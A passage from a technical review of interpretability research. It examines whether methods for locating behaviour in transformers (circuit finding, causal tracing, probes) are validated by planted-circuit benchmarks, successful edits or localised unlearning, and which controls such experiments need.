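Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to follow the compiled programs. They assigned each step of a program to an attention head or feed-forward block, then replaced that step's value with its value on another input, in both the program and the network. They trained the network to give the same output as the program after each replacement.

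This alone was not enough, because components with no assigned step could still affect the answer. The researchers therefore also replaced the activations of those components and penalised any change in the output. The resulting collection contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect objects. The researchers compared one network with an ordinarily trained one and found that their weights had very similar distributions.

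They then tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of the networks, scoring each by its AUC for connections between components. ACDC, which tests connections by patching them, did best overall, and a version of integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from it. Learned masks on components did clearly worse than ACDC, and ordinary attribution patching performed poorly. Chang and colleagues had instead found masks far ahead of integrated gradients. The two tests use different components and networks, so neither ranking holds in general.

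Gupta and colleagues suggest that the planting affected their result. They had trained the networks until every replacement gave the right output, which left very small gradients. Masks and attribution patching both depend on gradients, so both methods may have done worse than they would in an ordinary network.

The right answer also depends on the reference value used to replace a component. When Gupta and colleagues used the component's average or its value on another input, only the planted components affected the output. When they used zero, some other components also affected it. This is because the training allows an unassigned component to contribute a constant, which is preserved by an average but lost when the component is set to zero. They accept that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely true, though they also consider zero an unreliable reference value.

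### Planted locations and ordinary training

Weights outside the planted location also contribute to the behaviour. Suppose a researcher freezes a, b, u and v in the example network and trains only c, which makes c the planted location. Training raises c from 1 to 4, and y at x = 1 rises from 11 to 14. Zeroing each weight separately then lowers y by 6 for a, 6 for b, 4 for c, and 0.1 and 0 for the other two. These scores are exact, but c ranks below a and b and above u and v, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than a random order. The planted answer is correct about which weight training changed, but it omits other weights on which the output depends.

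Reciting the sentence about the Gamma variant also depends on frozen weights. A target function that subtracts the scores for similar unplanted text would cancel part of their contribution. Without this correction, a method can score lower for correctly identifying the frozen weights that contribute.

Planted locations are also more cleanly separated than natural ones. LACUNA keeps the information to forget and the information to retain in separate weights, but ordinary training does not enforce this separation. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026) reports that, with the data and unlearning method held fixed, models whose representations overlapped less achieved a better balance between forgetting and retaining. This held for all three methods tested. An edit that works cleanly on planted data may therefore do more damage in an ordinary model.

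The best evidence that success at finding planted weights carries over to naturally learned ones comes from the two benchmarks by Chang and colleagues. Masks did best both at finding planted neurons and at deleting naturally memorised text. But deletion is a form of ablation, so it can't independently confirm a location. The rankings also differed in part, since activation size beat integrated gradients at finding planted neurons in the Pythia models but did worse than it at deleting text.

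Gupta and colleagues argue that failure in these tests generalises more reliably than success, because a method that can't find a circuit in a tiny network with one task is unlikely to find one in a large language model. This is reasonable when the difficulty comes from the task, but some methods may have failed on their networks because planting left small gradients. Boglioni and colleagues raise the separate problem that memories in ordinary dense models may not be very localised. If so, a method could be excellent at finding planted weights and still have no small set of weights to find in a natural model.

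## Whether a successful edit shows that the location was right

Planted locations exist only in specially prepared networks. When a method picks out a location in an ordinary model, researchers often check it by editing the model there. If the behaviour changes as intended, they take this as evidence that the behaviour was located there. Wang and Veitch (2025) set out this usual argument in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*

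The example network shows the gap in this argument. At x = 1, the term max(u·x, v·x) adds 4 to y. Suppose a method wrongly attributes this contribution to the weight c. To test the claim, a researcher changes c from 1 to −3, and y falls from 11 to 7, exactly as it would if u and v were both zero. Other inputs hardly distinguish the two changes. At x = −1, editing c gives −6.9 and setting u and v to zero gives −7. But editing c does not change the term, which still adds 4 at x = 1.

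Changing a from 2 to 2/3, or b from 3 to 1, would also lower y to 7. The only weights that cannot individually lower y by 4 are u and v, because lowering one leaves the other in place. A successful edit therefore shows that a weight can influence the output, which is also true of many weights that play no part in the behaviour.

### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

Hase and colleagues tested the argument on facts, using causal tracing to locate them. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model in their example assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the original run into the noisy one, at one word and usually at several neighbouring layers, and computes

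tracing effect = P(right answer, noisy subject, activations restored) − P(right answer, noisy subject)

The editing method ROME relies on such results. It changes the output matrix of one MLP block so that the vector representing the subject leads to a new answer. By default, ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, because tracing effects averaged over many facts pointed to the early layers.

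Hase and colleagues made the comparison fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, replaced each with a false one by editing a single layer, and repeated this for nine layers. They measured success by

rewrite score = [P(new answer after edit) − P(new answer before edit)] / [1 − P(new answer before edit)]

Edits to a layer generally did not work better for facts with a larger tracing effect there, although they should have if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

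These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing also predicted little for other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most clearly related to edit success in an artificial task that copied the design of causal tracing, in which the edit had to produce the right answer when noise was added to the subject.

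Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do, and that an edit to one layer can override what the other layers contribute. They conclude that tracing doesn't necessarily show the best place to change the answer, but not that tracing is wrong.

Tracing has been more useful for choosing the word at which to edit. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing both pointed to the last word of the subject. The best layers for editing overlapped with those from tracing but did not fully match them, so Park and Jo chose the layers by testing edits directly. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and words with larger tracing effects generally gave better and more specific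 edits. But that study compared a set of configurations, and a method can pick good layers on average without predicting which layer suits a particular fact.

The layer that tracing identifies can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". Someone who wants to edit one layer would have to decide which of these prompts to trust.

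### Optimised edits at random attention heads

Wang and Veitch re-examined a method for making the chat model Alpaca-7B more truthful. The method trains a probe (a simple classifier) on the activations of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones. It takes the 16 heads with the most accurate probes as the proposed location. The edit then adds a fixed vector to each chosen head's output. This vector is based on the difference between the head's average activations for true and false answers.

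The edited models were scored by truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so that a model could not do well by giving empty answers. The 16 chosen heads did much better than random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. The comparison with random sets makes this look like strong evidence that the location was right.

However, the same activations determined both the location and the edit. If a head's probe is inaccurate, the difference between its average activations is probably noisy too, so the random heads may have received worse edits. Wang and Veitch therefore used gradient descent to find the best edit for each set of heads, training it to favour true answers over false ones. The optimised edit at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training the output matrices of all the attention blocks, but it often worked just as well at the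 random heads.

Of 24 random heads then tried one at a time, five worked as well as training the whole set of matrices, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

The optimised edit writes only through the chosen heads, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit to a random head could therefore use information from other heads in the layer, so the experiment doesn't show that all these heads carry information about truth. It does show that the edit's success is no reason to prefer the original 16 heads. The original 16 still did slightly better on multiple-choice tests, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers rather than what the model writes.

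Even the edit to a single head has 4,224 trainable numbers, and the earlier experiment on maths problems greatly improved a model by training only 13 numbers. An edit with this many trainable numbers can add a new influence on the output instead of adjusting an existing one.

### Unlearning with the right weights and the wrong ones

Localised unlearning rests on a similar assumption, that changing only the weights behind some piece of knowledge will spare the rest. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training two models to forget a tenth of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They used each of three attribution methods to select 10 per cent of the MLP neurons' output vectors, and updated only the selected vectors during this training.

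A model that forgets more usually retains less, so a comparison at one arbitrary moment can favour either side. Lee and colleagues therefore plotted retention against forgetting over the whole training run and measured the area under the curve:

| How the vectors were chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activation size | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
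| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random vectors did best in both models, although the lead over WAGLE in Llama was no larger than the variation between random draws.

The three methods might have chosen the wrong vectors. To rule this out, the researchers planted knowledge in known vectors. They first trained each model on nine tenths of the questions, then taught it the remaining tenth by changing only a random 10 per cent of the vectors. For unlearning, they trained either those vectors or a non-overlapping random 10 per cent. They compared the two choices across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, and all 16 p-values were above 0.3. With one common method in Llama, the area was 0.619 for the planted vectors and 0.625 for the others.

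They also tried a more direct training objective, making each MLP block's output match its output before the model learned the material. The wrong vectors could do this about as well as the planted ones.

Five runs per comparison may have been too few to reveal a small advantage for the planted vectors. The sets were also large. Ten per cent of Llama's vectors is about 1,400 per layer, which may have been enough to cancel the effect of the planted ones when a much smaller set might not have been. All the measures of forgetting came from the model's outputs, so they could not show whether knowledge had been removed or overridden. Boglioni and colleagues did test for later leaks in LACUNA, but without a control that used random weights.

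Training can also make a location out of date. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on several tasks and tracked which weight matrices mattered for each. The set of important attention matrices changed a lot during training, and the set of important MLP matrices changed less. In one experiment, they trained only the 800 matrices most important for arithmetic at the start. This worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP. Training the matrices that were important after an earlier training run worked much better.

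In an unlearning test, training the located matrices made the model answer 73.6 per cent of questions about hazardous biology wrongly, against 71.6 per cent for randomly chosen matrices. For the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, the figures were 95.5 and 95.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues think location helps more with facts because models store them mainly in MLPs, but a two-point gain supports this only modestly.

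### Where a model looks up a fact and where it reads it out

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localisation helps if it finds the right stage of the computation. When a model answers a question about an athlete, some MLP layers first add information about the athlete's sport to the residual stream. Later heads and MLPs turn that information into an answer. Causal tracing and attribution patching score components by their effect on the output, so Guo and colleagues expected them to score the later, readout stage higher. An edit there could leave the fact available to other parts of the model.

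To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to read the sport from the activations after each layer and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. For more varied facts, where such probes would not work, they looked for MLPs that affected the answer through the readout components.

They then fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. The lookup, tracing and random locations all had the same number of trainable parameters. The results differed most when the researchers changed the form of the question. In multiple-choice tests, models edited at the lookup stage chose the new sport more often than models edited at the other locations, by more than 40 per cent. The comparisons included random MLPs and all MLPs, so editing MLPs does not alone explain the advantage.

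The edits at the lookup stage were also harder to undo. The researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the affected athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten information in models whose edits were guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent in models edited at the lookup stage.

Probe results also hinted at why. Probes could still recover nearly all the original sports from the early layers after edits guided by tracing, and recovered them least often after lookup edits. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Guo and colleagues had also used probes to choose the lookup layers. The multiple-choice and retraining tests do not have this problem, but the retraining test was informative for only one of the tasks. In the others, the facts came back too easily or hardly at all, regardless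 of where the edit was made. When the task was to change the sport of every player of one sport, most locations did about equally well.

These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured whether an edit produced the new answer, which an edit to almost any layer can achieve. Their paraphrases reworded the prompt but kept it as a sentence for the model to complete, which is a much easier test than a switch to multiple choice.

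In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in models that answer questions about photographs. They taught the models facts about invented people and then tried to remove the facts about some of them. Causal tracing pointed to certain MLP layers for faces and to later attention layers at the last word of the prompt. When they transplanted weights from the trained model into the original, MLP weights alone restored about 80 per cent of what MLP and attention weights restored together, while attention weights alone restored 58 per cent.

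In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they ran the same unlearning method on different parts of the model. The MLP sets had equal numbers of layers:

| Part trained | Correct answers about people to forget | Correct answers about other people |
|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| Whole language model | 60.0% | 73.5% |
| MLPs with the largest tracing effects | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| MLPs with middling effects | 66.0% | 72.3% |
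| MLPs with the smallest effects | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Random MLPs | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention near its tracing peak | 74.0% | 76.5% |

Training the random layers caused the most forgetting but also ruined the model, so forgetting alone does not show that the location was right. The attention layers also had large tracing effects, but training them removed little, so tracing alone was not a sufficient guide.

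Ko and colleagues ran each test only once and trained all the sets with the same settings. Gentler training of the random layers might have produced selective forgetting, which is why Lee and colleagues compared whole curves. Their complete method also resisted retraining better than training the whole model did. Retraining on some of the forgotten people raised correct answers about the others by an average of 2.3 percentage points with their method and 8.7 with whole-model training. But their method also trained the model to keep describing the photographs correctly, so the choice of layers may not explain the whole difference.

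### Suppressed knowledge

The edit to c left the term it was meant to remove intact. Hong and colleagues found something similar in language models after unlearning. They collected 285 concept vectors (output vectors of MLP neurons, such as one that promotes "Harry", "Pot" and "Herm") from two models and checked whether unlearning a concept changed its vector.

To measure changes in the vector, they compared the 200 words it promoted most strongly before and after unlearning. To measure changes in behaviour, they compared the model's answers with its original ones, using a score of 1 for identical wording. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the results included:

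| Method | Overlap of promoted words | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on text about the concept | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| Preference training with a penalty on other changes | 0.980 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
| MEMIT, replacing facts with a meaningless answer | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| Damaging the concept vector | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

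Gradient ascent trains the model to make the text less likely, and MEMIT is similar to ROME but edits several layers. The two fine-tuning methods changed the answers a great deal but left the concept vector almost unchanged. Damaging the concept vector changed less than 0.001 per cent of the model's parameters but had a large effect on the answers, while damaging a random vector had almost no effect.

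The last row also shows that damaging the vector was not very specific at these settings, since answers about other concepts changed nearly as much as answers about the target. A smaller test on ten concepts gives better evidence. Hong and colleagues varied the strength of each method and tried to recover the removed knowledge. In Llama, damaging the vectors could keep the score for other concepts at 0.7 to 0.8 while recovery attempts scored no more than 0.05. Recovery attempts scored far higher after fine-tuning that preserved other answers equally well. Recovery attempts also tended to make the concept vectors more active again, which suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed their use.

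The benchmark's design favours damaging the vectors, because the researchers kept only vectors where they had already found that damage changed answers about the concept and left other answers largely unaffected. They also accept that many concepts may have no such vector. The results therefore show that a model can stop giving an answer while weights that support it remain intact, but they do not show that each concept is located in one vector.

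### Changing, removing and explaining a behaviour

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from treating three aims as one. Someone who wants to change an answer needs an edit that works, carries over to other wordings and leaves other answers unchanged, whether or not the original answer came from the edited weights. It is sensible to try editing several places and keep the best edit, as Park and Jo did.

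Removing knowledge durably is harder than overriding it, because the information must not return under a different form of question or after further training. The location matters more here, since an override leaves the original weights in place, where they can still produce the information. Other weights may also hold the same information, so the edit has to deal with those too.

An explanation is a claim about the unedited network. An edit that tunes weights to produce the expected change is weak evidence for such a claim, because it can give the weights a role they never had. Changing the weight c to −3 made the 4 disappear, even though c had not supplied it. Ablation and weight patching are more informative because the new values are fixed in advance, either at zero or at the values in another checkpoint, so the researcher can't tune them until the expected change appears. Both methods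 still have the problems with backups and joint effects described earlier.

Some practical uses require this stricter kind of explanation. Wang and Veitch give the example of monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads. This would be safe only if those heads were unique or at least necessary for truthful answers. If other heads could change the answers just as easily, the monitor could miss the change.

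### Controls for an editing experiment

*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) lists three standard requirements for an edit: it should produce the intended answer, carry over to equivalent prompts, and not apply where it shouldn't. These requirements test the edit. To test the location as well, researchers have to compare it with others:

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
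|---|---|
| Edit several random sets of components, optimising each edit separately | Almost any location would do |
| Edit random components of the same type in the same layers | Only the layer or type of component matters |
| Allow the same number of trainable weights, and compare edits that are equally successful | The preferred location received a larger or better-tuned edit |
| Test unrelated behaviours | The edit caused general damage |
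| Test paraphrases and other question formats | The edit affected only one kind of prompt |
| Retrain on some of the removed facts and test the others | The edit hid the knowledge without removing it |

The audit of seven scoring methods already showed that the layer-matched control is useful. Of the editing studies here, Guo and colleagues' study comes closest to covering the whole list.

Equal edit size is hard to define, because a limit on how far weights may move can favour whichever weight has the largest gradient. Suppose no weight in the example network may move by more than 1.5. Then only a can lower y by 4, because y is most sensitive to it. Changing a to 20 and b to 0.3 leaves the function unchanged, but now only b can lower y by that much. Comparing edits that have the same number of trainable weights and the same level of success avoids this particular bias.

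Failed edits can also be useful. *MicroLens* (2026) studied questions that require an intermediate step, such as identifying Texas as the state that contains Dallas. "Texas" was readable from the model's activations both at "Dallas" and at the last word of the prompt. Replacing it at "Dallas", from layer 7, redirected the answer 92 to 98 per cent of the time. Replacing it at the last word almost never redirected the answer after a certain layer, so the model no longer used the readable word there. A failed edit to weights needs more careful interpretation, because a backup such as v may have taken over.
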